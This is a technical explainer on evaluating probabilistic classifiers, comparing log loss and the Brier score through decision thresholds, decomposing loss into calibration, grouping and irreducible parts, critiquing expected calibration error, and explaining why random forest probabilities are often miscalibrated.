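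With a weight of 1 at every threshold, the same calculation gives (1 − s)²/2 if the event occurs and s²/2 if it does not. This is half the one-error Brier score, so the score is twice the average regret over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. Flores and colleagues state that the two are equal, but the proof in their appendix ends with twice the average. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) gives the Brier score a weight of 2 at every threshold, which agrees with the proof. The missing factor doesn't change which classifier ranks higher.

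| Probability given to the class that occurred | Log loss | Brier score (one error counted) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.98 |
| 0.0001 | 9.210 | 0.9998 |
| 0 | infinite | 1 |

Lowering the probability a model gives the correct class from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the log loss but adds only 0.02 to the Brier score. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends log loss where confident errors would be catastrophic.

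A wrong report s affects only the users whose threshold c lies between s and the true probability p, since everyone else makes the same decision either way. Each affected user loses |c − p| on average, and with even weights these losses add up to an excess Brier score of (p − s)². *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) discusses an event with a true probability of 10%. A report of 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.100 and a report of 25% has 0.1125, so the report of 0 scores better. It misleads users with thresholds below 10%, while the report of 25% misleads users with thresholds between 10% and 25%, which is a wider band. Log loss reverses the order, with an expected loss of 0.398 for the report of 25% and an infinite one for the report of 0. This is the right order for a doctor who follows the 3% rule, because a report of 0 would lead the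 doctor to send the patient home.

### Selten's objection and the case for the Brier score

Selten's complaint about infinite penalties can be explained in terms of thresholds. A report of 0 for an event that occurs misleads every user, however low their threshold. Each tenfold drop in the threshold adds another 2.303 to the log loss, and the total is infinite because log loss includes users who would act on a one-in-a-trillion chance or any smaller one. If nobody acted on a chance below one in a thousand, the largest penalty would be 6.9.

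Clipping has the same effect as leaving out users whose thresholds are more extreme than the floor. A floor of 10⁻¹⁵ makes sense only if someone might act on a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, which is hardly ever true. Setting the floor near the lowest threshold of any real user would therefore keep the penalty for confident mistakes in line with the harm they do.

Bickel explains that Selten also wanted a score to be neutral, meaning that the expected penalty for reporting q when p is true should equal the penalty for reporting p when q is true. Selten proved that only the quadratic rule, on which the Brier score is based, has this property. With log loss, reporting 1% when the truth is 50% adds 1.61 to the expected loss, while reporting 50% when the truth is 1% adds 0.64. The expected Brier score rises by 0.24 in both cases.

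Whether neutrality is desirable depends on the users. Reporting 1% when the truth is 50% and reporting 50% when the truth is 1% both affect people with thresholds between 1% and 50%. The first mistake does the most harm to people with thresholds near 1%, who fail to act on a danger that is very serious to them. The second does the most harm to people with thresholds near 50%. Neutrality requires the two groups to count equally, but log loss gives more weight to the first. McCutcheon acknowledges that the quadratic rule is more popular but argues that the logarithmic rule should be the clear favourite. One of the main arguments for the logarithmic rule, locality, doesn't favour it when there are only two classes, because both rules then rank any two reports on a single case in the same order.

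A better reason to report the Brier score is that it is steadier. Obregon reports it beside log loss because it is bounded and doesn't depend on a choice of floor. Plaud and colleagues measured the difference in a setting where evaluators cannot see a classifier's probabilities and can only ask, once per case, whether the probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Some language models allow this through a setting that adds a constant to the score of one possible answer. The evaluator can get an unbiased estimate of either score by picking thresholds at random and averaging the weighted losses. The random thresholds add variance to the estimate, at most 1/3 per case for the Brier score. For log loss, the added variance per case is at most 1 if the classifier is calibrated, but it has no upper limit if the classifier makes confident errors. For example, an event that occurs after a report of 1%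 contributes about 78.

The choice between log loss and the Brier score also affects training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learner that needs more effort to produce more informative predictions. Log loss gives every threshold a weight of at least 4, against 2 for the Brier score, so it rewards the learner more for telling cases apart. Training with log loss therefore leads to predictions that are at least as useful for any later decision. This result holds only if the effort required for learning and the scale of the loss stay fixed. Multiplying the Brier score by 3, for example, would give it the larger weight at thresholds near 50%, and the comparison would no longer hold.

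### Thresholds that nobody uses

Assel and colleagues object that the Brier score is a poor guide when doctors care about only a narrow range of thresholds. They measure a test's value by its net benefit, which is the share of patients correctly treated minus t/(1 − t) times the share needlessly treated, where t is the threshold. At a 5% threshold, one needless treatment counts 1/19 as much as a correct one. Their example includes the two lymph node tests and two strategies that use no test. The last column comes from Flores and colleagues, who proposed the bounded score in reply.

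| Strategy | Accuracy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Bounded Brier score, 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 59% | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.12 |
| Treat everyone | 20% | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0.20 |
| Specific test | 86% | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.18 |
| Treat no one | 80% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.35 |

Higher net benefit and lower Brier scores are better. The ordinary Brier score ranks the specific test first and treating everyone last, although a missed case may be fatal and treatment is mild. It also favored the more specific rule in a published comparison of rules for diagnosing Zika virus. A rule that found 81% of infections and cleared 58% of uninfected people had a much worse Brier score than one that found 29% and cleared 97%.

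The scores in the table treat a yes/no test as if it reported probabilities of 0 and 1, which is unfair to any test. Assel and colleagues also replaced those probabilities with the actual frequency of disease after each result. The specific test still had the better Brier score, 0.117 against 0.139. Log loss gives the same order, 0.393 against 0.418, so switching from one proper score to the other doesn't resolve the objection. After a negative result on the specific test, 11.6% of patients still have the disease. A doctor with a 5% threshold would treat them anyway, so the test wouldn't change that doctor's decisions.

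Flores and colleagues accept that the full range of thresholds is too wide here, and average the regret over only the plausible part of it, from a to b. The calculation needs only small changes to the usual scores. First clip the report to the range from a to b, and call the result s′. The bounded log loss of a case is then

−ln s′ + ln b if the event occurs, and −ln(1 − s′) + ln(1 − a) if it does not

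Dividing by the width of the range in log-odds gives the average regret. (The formula in Flores et al. lacks the minus signs.) Similarly, the bounded Brier score is (1 − s′)² − (1 − b)² if the event occurs and s′² − a² if it does not. Dividing it by b − a gives twice the average regret, the value shown in the table. With a range of 5% to 20%, a report of 0 for an event that occurs has a bounded log loss of ln(0.20/0.05), or 1.386, whereas its ordinary log loss is infinite.

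Bounded scores are proper but not strictly proper. With a lower limit of 5%, reports of 0% and 4% earn the same score even if the true probability is 4%. This does no harm to users whose thresholds lie inside the range, but the score is a poor guide for anyone whose threshold lies outside it.

In the table, the bounded score differs from net benefit at 5% only in ranking the specific test above treating everyone. It does so because it also covers a threshold of 20%, where treating everyone has no net benefit. Flores and colleagues found the same near-agreement for four simulated prediction models, but their results need caution because the model labelled well calibrated has a worse Brier score (0.17) than one that underestimates risk (0.15). That should not happen if the second model is a distorted version of the first. In the original study by Assel and colleagues, the well-calibrated model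 scores 0.139 and the one that underestimates risk scores 0.154.

#### A breast cancer example

Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer is high enough, but they disagree about how high. The historical threshold is 1.66%, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 3%, and researchers often cite 2%. Flores and colleagues compared classifiers on a large American screening dataset. They included two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and trained one of them with an internal decision threshold of 2%.

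| Classifier | Log loss | Brier score | Bounded log loss, 1.66% to 3% | Bounded Brier score, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.156 | 0.0263 | 0.0153 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.155 | 0.0263 | 0.0153 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost, 2% threshold | 0.193 | 0.0415 | 0.0123 | 0.000545 |

The modified classifier has the worst overall scores, but within the range that doctors use, its bounded log loss is about 20% lower than the others'. Moderate changes to the range's limits did not alter this ranking, but widening the range towards 0 to 1 eventually reversed it. A hospital that picked the classifier with the lowest ordinary log loss would have chosen a worse one for prescribing tamoxifen. The example uses a single dataset and a classifier tuned for the range on which it was judged, so it shows that such reversals can happen but is little evidence of how often they do.

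### When the threshold is known, or a quota replaces it

If everyone who uses a classifier acts at the same threshold, only the regret at that threshold matters. Net benefit at threshold c equals the event's overall frequency minus R(c)/(1 − c), so it ranks classifiers on the same cases in the same order as regret does. Log loss is the wrong final test in this situation, because a classifier could improve it by sharpening probabilities between 40% and 60% without changing any decision made at a 3% threshold. Assel and colleagues object to using the Brier score to decide whether doctors should adopt a test, but they stress that they have no general argument against it and have used it themselves in the early stages of building models.

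Guidance for medical AI is similar. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and recommends four things as essential to report: AUC-ROC, which measures ranking; a calibration plot; a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit across thresholds; and a plot of the probabilities given to patients with and without the condition. Neither log loss nor the Brier score is on the list. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) compared net benefit with the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, in cancer detection and found that net benefit did better. F1 was highest for a more specific test, even though missing a cancer was the greater danger.

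Net benefit is harder to average over several thresholds because it assumes that treating a sick patient is worth the same to everyone, but patients' thresholds may differ because some mind the side effects more than others. Flores and colleagues prefer to average regret, which holds the harm of an untreated disease fixed and lets the burden of treatment vary. Their method also makes an assumption, that treatment is equally burdensome for sick and healthy patients.

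Suppose a hospital must fill a quota of K intensive care beds. If P patients need a bed and T of them get one, the total cost is cK + (1 − c)P − T. Only T depends on which patients are chosen, so the hospital just needs to rank patients correctly, even if the scores are badly calibrated. When K varies, Flores and colleagues recommend AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. For decisions without a quota, Hand showed in 2009 that a calibrated classifier's AUC-ROC reflects an average regret in which the classifier's own scores are the thresholds. Hand objected that the harm assigned to missing a case of disease then depends on the model trained to predict it.

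### Tasks with different class frequencies

A log loss of 0.06 would be excellent for an event that happens half the time, but for an event that happens 1% of the time, it is worse than the 0.056 from reporting 1% for everyone. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) recommends dividing a classifier's log loss by that of the best constant report, which has a log loss equal to the entropy of the class frequencies in the test data. A result above 1 means the classifier is worse than the constant, and its developer should discard or recalibrate it. Flores and colleagues subtract the same ratio from 1 to get a skill score, which is 0 for the constant report and 1 for perfect predictions. For an event that happens 20% of the time, the constant report has a Brier score of 0.16, so a classifier that scores 0.10 has a skill of 37.5%.

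Dividing log loss by the entropy removes the effect of class frequency but not of how predictable the cases are. Hoessly compares three populations in which the event happens half the time. In the first, everyone has a true probability of 0.5. In the second, the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the third, half the people are certain to have the event and half are certain not to. A classifier that reports the true probabilities has expected Brier scores of 0.25, about 0.17 and 0, and expected log losses of 0.693, 0.5 and 0. Dividing these log losses by the entropy gives 1, 0.72 and 0. A normalised score near 1 may therefore mean that the classifier is useless or that the event is hard to predict.

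### What researchers report

Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability of computer systems) and CHIL (health). They counted which measures appeared in the papers with a binary classifier.

| Measure | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
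| AUC-ROC | | | 78.8% |
| AUC-PR | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

AUC-PR is another ranking measure, based on precision and sensitivity. Proper scores were rare, though Flores and colleagues give two summaries of the figures. One puts the Brier score below 15% and log loss below 5%, and the other puts proper scores together below 15% overall and below 5% at ICML.

Results from a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, confirmed the main pattern, and the researchers checked a handful of papers by hand. The counts for accuracy, AUC-ROC and AUC-PR held up well, while those for precision and sensitivity sometimes required a judgement call. Sonnet's results also suggested that the great majority of decisions in these papers were made case by case, without a quota. If so, many of the health papers used a ranking measure for decisions that depend on a threshold. This is less certain, because Flores and colleagues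 left the type of decision out of their summary, saying that it required more complex reasoning.

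## How much of a log loss comes from poor calibration, and how is that part measured?

A classifier can have a high log loss because its probabilities are distorted, because it gives the same probabilities to cases that differ, or because the outcomes are hard to predict. The expected log loss splits into three parts that match these causes. A developer can correct distorted probabilities after training, but separating cases better takes a better classifier, and making the outcomes more predictable takes more informative data.

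### The three parts of a log loss

Consider all the cases that receive the same report s. Each case has its own true probabilities q, which average over the group to c, the frequencies with which the classes occur in it. Since s is the same throughout the group, the group's expected log loss depends only on s and c. Adding and subtracting the entropy of c splits it in two, as in the proof that honest reports have the lowest log loss:

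−Σ c_k ln s_k = Σ c_k ln(c_k / s_k) + (−Σ c_k ln c_k)

The first sum on the right is the calibration loss, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the frequencies to the report. It is zero if the report is calibrated. The second is the entropy of c, which splits again in the same way because the q average to c:

−Σ c_k ln c_k = average of Σ q_k ln(q_k / c_k) + average of (−Σ q_k ln q_k)

Here the first term is the grouping loss, which is zero only if all cases with the same report have the same true probabilities. The second is the irreducible loss, the average entropy of the true probabilities. Averaging over all reports gives

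Expected log loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.9 in half the cases and 0.6 in the other half, and a classifier reports 0.95 in every case. The event happens 75% of the time.

| Part | What it compares | Log loss | Brier score (one error counted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration loss | The report, 0.95, with the frequency, 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.040 |
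| Grouping loss | The frequency, 0.75, with the true probabilities, 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.063 | 0.0225 |
| Irreducible loss | The true probabilities with the outcomes | 0.499 | 0.165 |
| Total | | 0.787 | 0.2275 |

Replacing 0.95 with 0.75 lowers the log loss to 0.562 by removing the calibration loss. To remove the grouping loss as well, the classifier would have to report 0.9 for one kind of case and 0.6 for the other. Accuracy stays at 75% through both changes because all the reported probabilities exceed 0.5.

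Many authors split log loss into only two parts, the calibration loss and the refinement loss, which is the sum of the grouping and irreducible losses. In the example, the refinement loss is 0.562, the log loss that remains after perfect recalibration. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) trace the two-part split to Sanders, who derived it for the Brier score in 1963. Bröcker extended it to all proper scores in 2009, and Kull and Flach split the refinement loss into grouping and irreducible losses in 2015.

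Whether a loss is irreducible depends on the available data. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows that under log loss, the grouping loss equals the information about the outcome that a case's features contain but its reported probability omits. If the features did not distinguish the two kinds of case, no model using them could remove the 0.063, so it would count as irreducible. A new measurement that separated the two kinds would turn it back into grouping loss.

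Grouping loss is hard to estimate because nobody observes true probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound by taking cases with the same predicted probability and dividing them into regions of similar features. The bound misses differences within each region. If a classifier predicts 0.7 and the event happens 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another of equal size, grouping loss adds at least 0.024 to the average log loss for those cases. With this method, they found grouping loss in pre-trained vision and language networks, notably on data unlike the training data.

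Reducing one part of the loss can increase another. Shaker and Hüllermeier show this with decision trees of different sizes on a toy problem, using the Brier score summed over both classes. A tree with a single leaf had no calibration loss but a grouping loss of 0.15. One split cut the grouping loss to 0.025 and raised the calibration loss to only 0.005. Splitting until every leaf was pure raised the calibration loss to 0.29, because each leaf's probability was then estimated from very little data. The grouping loss also rose, to 0.12, because the tree could output only 0 or 1 and so divided the cases into just two groups. The irreducible loss was 0.35 for all three trees.

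A similar conflict arises when neural networks are trained. Developers usually keep the version of a network that had the lowest log loss on validation data. When Berta and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10, the calibration and refinement losses reached their lowest points at different times, so the version with the lowest log loss had the lowest value of neither. They recommend choosing the version with the lowest loss after recalibration, and then recalibrating it. This helped on most of the 65 larger tabular datasets they tried, though results on small datasets were noisier.

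### Calibrated means that no relabelling helps

A relabelling replaces each reported probability with another, such as every 0.95 with 0.75. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that, for any strictly proper loss, a two-class predictor is calibrated if and only if no relabelling lowers its expected loss.

First suppose that the predictor is calibrated. Among cases with report v, the event happens with probability v. A proper loss has its lowest expected value when the report equals the true probability, so changing v to anything else cannot lower the expected loss for those cases. Averaging over all reports shows that no remapping of the reports can lower the overall expected loss.

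If the predictor is not calibrated, we can replace each report v with c(v), the frequency of the event among cases that receive v. Under a strictly proper loss, this lowers the average loss among cases where c(v) differs from v and doesn't change the loss elsewhere. Those cases make up a positive share of the total, so the overall average loss falls too.

Berta and colleagues extend the result to any number of classes and quantify it. The calibration loss is the largest reduction in loss that any relabelling can achieve, and replacing every report with its observed frequency gives that reduction.

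These results allow any relabelling, including ones that jump abruptly between neighbouring reports. Błasiok and colleagues do not expect neural networks to be able to carry out such jumps, or to be perfectly calibrated, so they also prove a version for nearly calibrated predictors that allows only gradual changes. Their relabellings shift each report v by an amount η(v), and the shifts for two reports may differ by no more than the reports themselves do. Let G be the largest fall in the squared loss (y − v)² from any such relabelling. Let S be the smooth calibration error, which is the largest average of (y − v)η(v) over all such functions η with values between −1 and 1. Then

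S² ≤ G ≤ 2S

Both bounds follow from expanding the square. Shifting v by η lowers the squared loss by 2(y − v)η − η². The average of the first term is at most 2S, and the second term only reduces the gain, so G ≤ 2S. For the lower bound, shifting v by S times the η that gives S lowers the average loss by at least 2S² − S² = S². Moving any result below 0 up to 0, or above 1 down to 1, cannot raise the loss, so G ≥ S². In the example, every report is 0.2 too high, so S is 0.2 and the squared loss falls by 0.04, which equals S².

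For log loss, Błasiok and colleagues shift the log-odds by at most 4 in either direction, because shifting the probability could make the gain in log loss arbitrarily larger than the smooth calibration error. With log-odds shifts, the gain G satisfies 2S² ≤ G ≤ 4S, where S is defined slightly differently and allows only functions that vary a quarter as fast with the log-odds. In the example, this S is also 0.2, so G must lie between 0.08 and 0.8, and it is 0.225.

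### Training on log loss does not guarantee calibration

Training a model on log loss does not guarantee calibration, even though the true probabilities minimise expected log loss and are calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues quote the scikit-learn user guide as having claimed such a guarantee for logistic regression, and they give a counterexample.

In a simple example, two classes are equally common, and a feature x is spread evenly from −3 to 1 in class 0 and from −1 to 3 in class 1. The true probability of class 1 is 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest log loss rises from about 0.19 at x = −1 to about 0.81 at x = 1. Throughout that range, class 1 occurs half the time, whatever the predicted probability.

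The fitted model has a log loss of about 0.42, against 0.35 for the true probabilities. Each value of x gets a different reported probability, so there is no grouping loss, and the whole difference of about 0.08 is calibration loss. Remapping the reported probabilities with a two-step function would remove it, but logistic regression cannot produce steps. It could have produced a constant 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated here but has a log loss of 0.69. Minimising log loss favoured the fitted model over this constant because the model gains more by telling cases apart than it loses through poor calibration.

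Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, study training with a penalty of strength λ on complex functions. Suppose that applying any gradually varying adjustment to a model's outputs gives another model in the same family. Then the smooth calibration error on the training data is at most √(λ + e), where e is how far training fell short of the best possible objective. On new data, the bound adds terms for the richness of the family and the size of the sample. They prove that one standard family, built on the Laplace kernel, meets the condition when the input is a single number. With several inputs it fails the condition, but a weaker guarantee still holds, which tightens more slowly as the amount of data grows.

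Błasiok and colleagues use the same idea to suggest why many recent neural networks are well calibrated without correction. A few extra layers can carry out a gradual relabelling, so if such a relabelling would noticeably lower the loss, further training should have found it. They call this argument informal. It also requires a low loss on new data, and a network that has memorised a small training set may have a low loss only on that set. Decision trees have the same problem. Relabelling a tree just changes the numbers in its leaves, so a tree that minimises log loss is calibrated on the data used to fit it, but not necessarily on other data.

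### Reliability diagrams and ECE

A reliability diagram groups test cases into bins by reported probability, often ten or fifteen bins of equal width. For each bin, it plots the share of cases in which the event happened against the average reported probability. A calibrated classifier's points lie near the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that the event happened less often than reported, and a point above means that it happened more often.

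In a reliability diagram for two classes, an overconfident classifier has points above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. Underconfidence reverses this and gives an S-shaped curve. With many classes, most diagrams plot only the top class's probability against accuracy, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. A good diagram shows how many cases each bin holds, since a point based on five cases can be far from the diagonal by chance.

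The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. For each bin, take the gap between the average report and the observed frequency, ignoring its sign, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |frequency in bin b − average report in bin b|

Here is the calculation for an invented spam filter tested on 1,000 emails.

| Reported probability of spam | Emails | Average report | Share that was spam | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
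|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 400 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.016 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 300 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | | 0.061 |

The filter's reported probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by about six percentage points on average, and it is overconfident at both low and high probabilities. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the area between the reliability curve and the diagonal, with more weight on the probabilities the filter reports most often.

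The loss from poor calibration has to be calculated separately from ECE, which is not a part of the log loss. Suppose for simplicity that every email received exactly its bin's average report. The log loss is then 0.487. Perfectly correcting the filter, by replacing each report with the observed frequency in its bin, would lower the log loss to 0.458. The calibration loss is therefore about 0.028, or 6% of the total.

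### How ECE misleads

ECE depends on the number of bins. In a wide bin, errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, a classifier might report 0.82 for half the cases in a bin and 0.98 for the rest, when the event happens 90% of the time in both halves. The bin's gap is then zero, although every report is off by 0.08. Narrower bins reduce this problem but contain fewer cases, so the event's frequency in a bin rarely matches even a correct probability exactly, and ECE counts the difference as error.

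For a perfectly calibrated two-class classifier with reports spread evenly from 0 to 1, this second effect produces an expected ECE of roughly 0.31 divided by the square root of the number of cases per bin. With 15 bins, that is 0.07 on 300 test cases and 0.007 on 30,000. Using four times as many bins doubles both figures. Shaker and Hüllermeier cite an experiment by Gruber and Buettner in which, with little data, a perfectly calibrated model could have a higher estimated error than a mediocre one. Two ECE values are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same number of cases and the same bins.

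Without bins, a tiny change in predictions can cause a large jump in ECE. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) gives an example with two equally common inputs, one that always has outcome 0 and one that always has outcome 1. Predicting 0.5 for both is calibrated, so ECE is 0. Predicting 0.499 for the first and 0.501 for the second raises ECE to 0.499, because each prediction now corresponds to only one outcome. These jumps may matter less in practice. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) compared binned ECE with a continuous version on pre-trained image classifiers and found that the two stayed close.

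#### The reward for constant forecasts

A more serious fault is that ECE favours classifiers that never vary their reports. Multiplying out the formula gives

ECE = (1/n) × Σ over bins of |sum of (outcome − report) in the bin|

Replacing every report with the overall average report cannot raise ECE. It merges all the bins into one, where errors from different bins can cancel, and the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. For example, giving all 1,000 emails the filter's average report of 0.459 lowers its ECE from 0.061 to 0.015. But the filter then no longer distinguishes between emails, and its log loss rises from 0.487 to 0.687.

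Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that the same holds for every calibration measure known before theirs, on every possible set of outcomes. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities can even score worse than one who does not. In their example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities has an ECE of at least 1/3 when it is computed without bins, because no two reports are equal and each is compared with a single outcome.

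They propose a measure without this fault. It splits the reports into two bins at a random point, squares the sum of the errors in each bin, adds the squares, divides by n², and averages the result over all splitting points. Its expected value is the sum of two terms. The first is zero when the reports equal the true probabilities, and the reports don't affect the second, so reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. The measure still covers only calibration, so the score of a constant forecast at the event's overall frequency also approaches zero on large samples.

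Constant forecasts can score well on calibration, which can distort published comparisons. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) measured the accuracy of an ImageNet-trained vision transformer on 10,000 calibration images. They then used that accuracy as the probability of the model's top class for every image and split the remainder evenly among the other 999 classes. On 40,000 test images, they compared this method with temperature scaling, which sharpens or softens all the probabilities with one adjustable number, and histogram binning, which replaces each reported probability with the observed frequency in its bin.

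| Correction | Accuracy | ECE (top class) | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 0.051 | infinite | 0.272 |
| Same confidence for every image | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.447 | 0.275 |

The trick has by far the best ECE and leaves accuracy unchanged, so it would look like the best method in a paper that reported only those two numbers. But its log loss more than doubles, because the true class receives a probability of about 0.00015 on each of the 14.9% of images that the model gets wrong, which gives a loss of 8.8 on each of those images. Histogram binning nearly halves ECE, but it lowers accuracy and gives some true classes a probability of zero. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report only accuracy and ECE or close variants of it. They do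 not dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed, but they urge researchers to report a proper score as well.

### Improvement in a proper score after recalibration

To judge a correction, an evaluator can apply it and see how far a proper score falls on test data. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, a benchmark of correction methods, call this the post-hoc improvement:

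Improvement = (loss before the correction) − (loss after the correction)

A correction works only from the classifier's report, so it cannot separate cases that received the same report. The refinement loss therefore cannot fall. It stays the same if the correction gives different reports different new values, and it can rise if the correction merges them. In terms of the two-part split,

Improvement = (fall in calibration loss) − (rise in refinement loss)

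Any improvement in log loss from a correction must come from better calibration, but the change in log loss also includes the harm from any information the correction discards. For the spam filter, replacing each report with its bin's frequency improves the log loss by 0.028, while replacing every report with the same constant worsens it by 0.200, although both lower ECE. The 0.028 overstates the improvement because the bin frequencies come from the same emails used for scoring, not from a separate calibration set.

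The measure needs no bins and works for any number of classes. Berta and colleagues mainly use the Brier score because log loss can be infinite. They report ECE only as a diagnostic, partly because binned ECE favours corrections that also use bins. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) warns that ECE estimates of improvement can be highly misleading, while estimates based on proper scores are robust to the amount of data.

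The same approach can estimate the average gap that ECE is meant to measure. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, learn a recalibration function on part of the test data and use it on the rest only to decide whether the true frequency lies above or below each reported probability s. A case with outcome y (1 or 0) contributes y − s if the decision is "above" and s − y if it is "below". These contributions average to the true gap when the decision is right and to minus the gap when it is wrong, so on average the estimate can be too low but never too high.

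To test this, they built datasets with a known calibration error by fitting maps from reported probabilities to frequencies for 176 two-class classifiers and 168 with more classes, then drawing new labels from those maps. The median true gap for the two-class classifiers was 0.012, which sampling noise can easily exceed. Most methods that learned the map and measured the gap on the same cases, as binned ECE does, overestimated the gap in 69% to 98% of the two-class datasets, compared with 13% to 34% for methods that measured it on held-out cases. Yet with two classes, ECE with 15 equal-size bins was statistically tied with the main version of V-ECE for accuracy in estimating the gap, and same-data methods were better at ranking models by it. With more classes, V-ECE was clearly the most accurate.

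The fall in a proper score after correction usually understates the calibration loss, because no learned correction is perfect. The shortfall matters most when the loss is small. In the same tests, with two classes, the held-out method recovered a median of 84% of the average gap but only 37% of the calibration loss under the Brier score. With more classes, the median for the Brier score was 30%. A small improvement is therefore weak evidence that a classifier was well calibrated to begin with. This problem doesn't affect comparisons between corrections of the same classifier, because the loss before correction is the same for all of them and cancels out.

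## Why are random forest probabilities often poorly calibrated?

A random forest averages the probabilities predicted by many decision trees. It is often among the most accurate classifiers for tabular data, but its probabilities can be wrong in two opposite ways. Averaging pulls them towards the middle, which makes the forest underconfident. Growing each tree until it fits its training cases exactly makes the probabilities too extreme. Underconfidence tends to dominate when the classes are well separated, and overconfidence when the classes overlap heavily and the trees are similar.

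### How a forest produces a probability

Breiman introduced random forests in 2001. The standard algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample, which means picking N cases at random from the N training cases and putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Grow a decision tree on that sample. At every split, pick a few features at random and use the best split that those features allow.
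3. Keep splitting until every leaf contains a single class, or until a preset limit on depth or leaf size stops the growth.
4. Repeat for every tree in the forest.
5. For a new case, find the leaf it reaches in each tree, take the class frequencies among the training cases in that leaf, and average them over all the trees.

A bootstrap sample omits a given case with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is close to e⁻¹, or 0.368, so each tree trains on about 63.2% of the cases. *Simulation of complex data structures for planning of studies* gives this figure in its description of the usual set-up, in which leaves may contain as few as one case. By default, scikit-learn grows 100 trees with no depth limit and considers √p of the p features at each split.

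The two random choices make the trees differ, so their errors partly cancel. The forest's probability for a class is a weighted average of the labels of the training cases that share a leaf with the new case in at least one tree. If every leaf is pure, each tree outputs 0 or 1, and the forest's probability is the share of trees that output 1.

### Trees that vote and trees that report frequencies

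If a tree stops growing before its leaves are pure, it can contribute to the forest's average in two ways. A probability tree outputs the class frequencies in the leaf, such as 0.7 and 0.3. A voting tree outputs 1 for the most common class in the leaf and 0 for the others.

*Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018) describes counting the trees' votes to estimate probabilities as common practice, and gives a simulated example in which a forest has the lowest possible error rate but very poor probabilities. Suppose that class 1 has a true probability of 0.7 for a group of similar cases, and that each tree puts them in a leaf with 21 independently drawn training cases. Class 1 has the majority in about 97% of such leaves, so a forest of voting trees gives a probability of 0.97. A forest of probability trees, which averages the class proportions in the leaves, gives 0.70. Both choose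 class 1, so they are equally accurate, but the expected log loss is 1.07 for the voting trees and 0.61 for the probability trees. The vote share measures how often class 1 has the majority in a leaf, which can be far from the probability of class 1.

Voting does not always give worse probabilities. Shaker and Hüllermeier report that Boström compared the two kinds of tree in 2008 and found better Brier scores with voting trees, but better accuracy and AUC-ROC with probability trees. Averaging the probability trees seemed to pull their reports towards equal probabilities for all classes. Voting offsets this because it exaggerates each tree's report. Boström proposed keeping the probability trees and sharpening their average:

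new report = r × p₀ + (1 − r) × p

Here p is the forest's probability vector, p₀ assigns probability 1 to the top class of p, and r is a number chosen on a calibration set to minimise the Brier score. With r = 0.2, probabilities of (0.7, 0.3) become (0.76, 0.24). The predicted label doesn't change, so neither does accuracy. The formula can only raise the top probability, so it cannot correct an overconfident forest.

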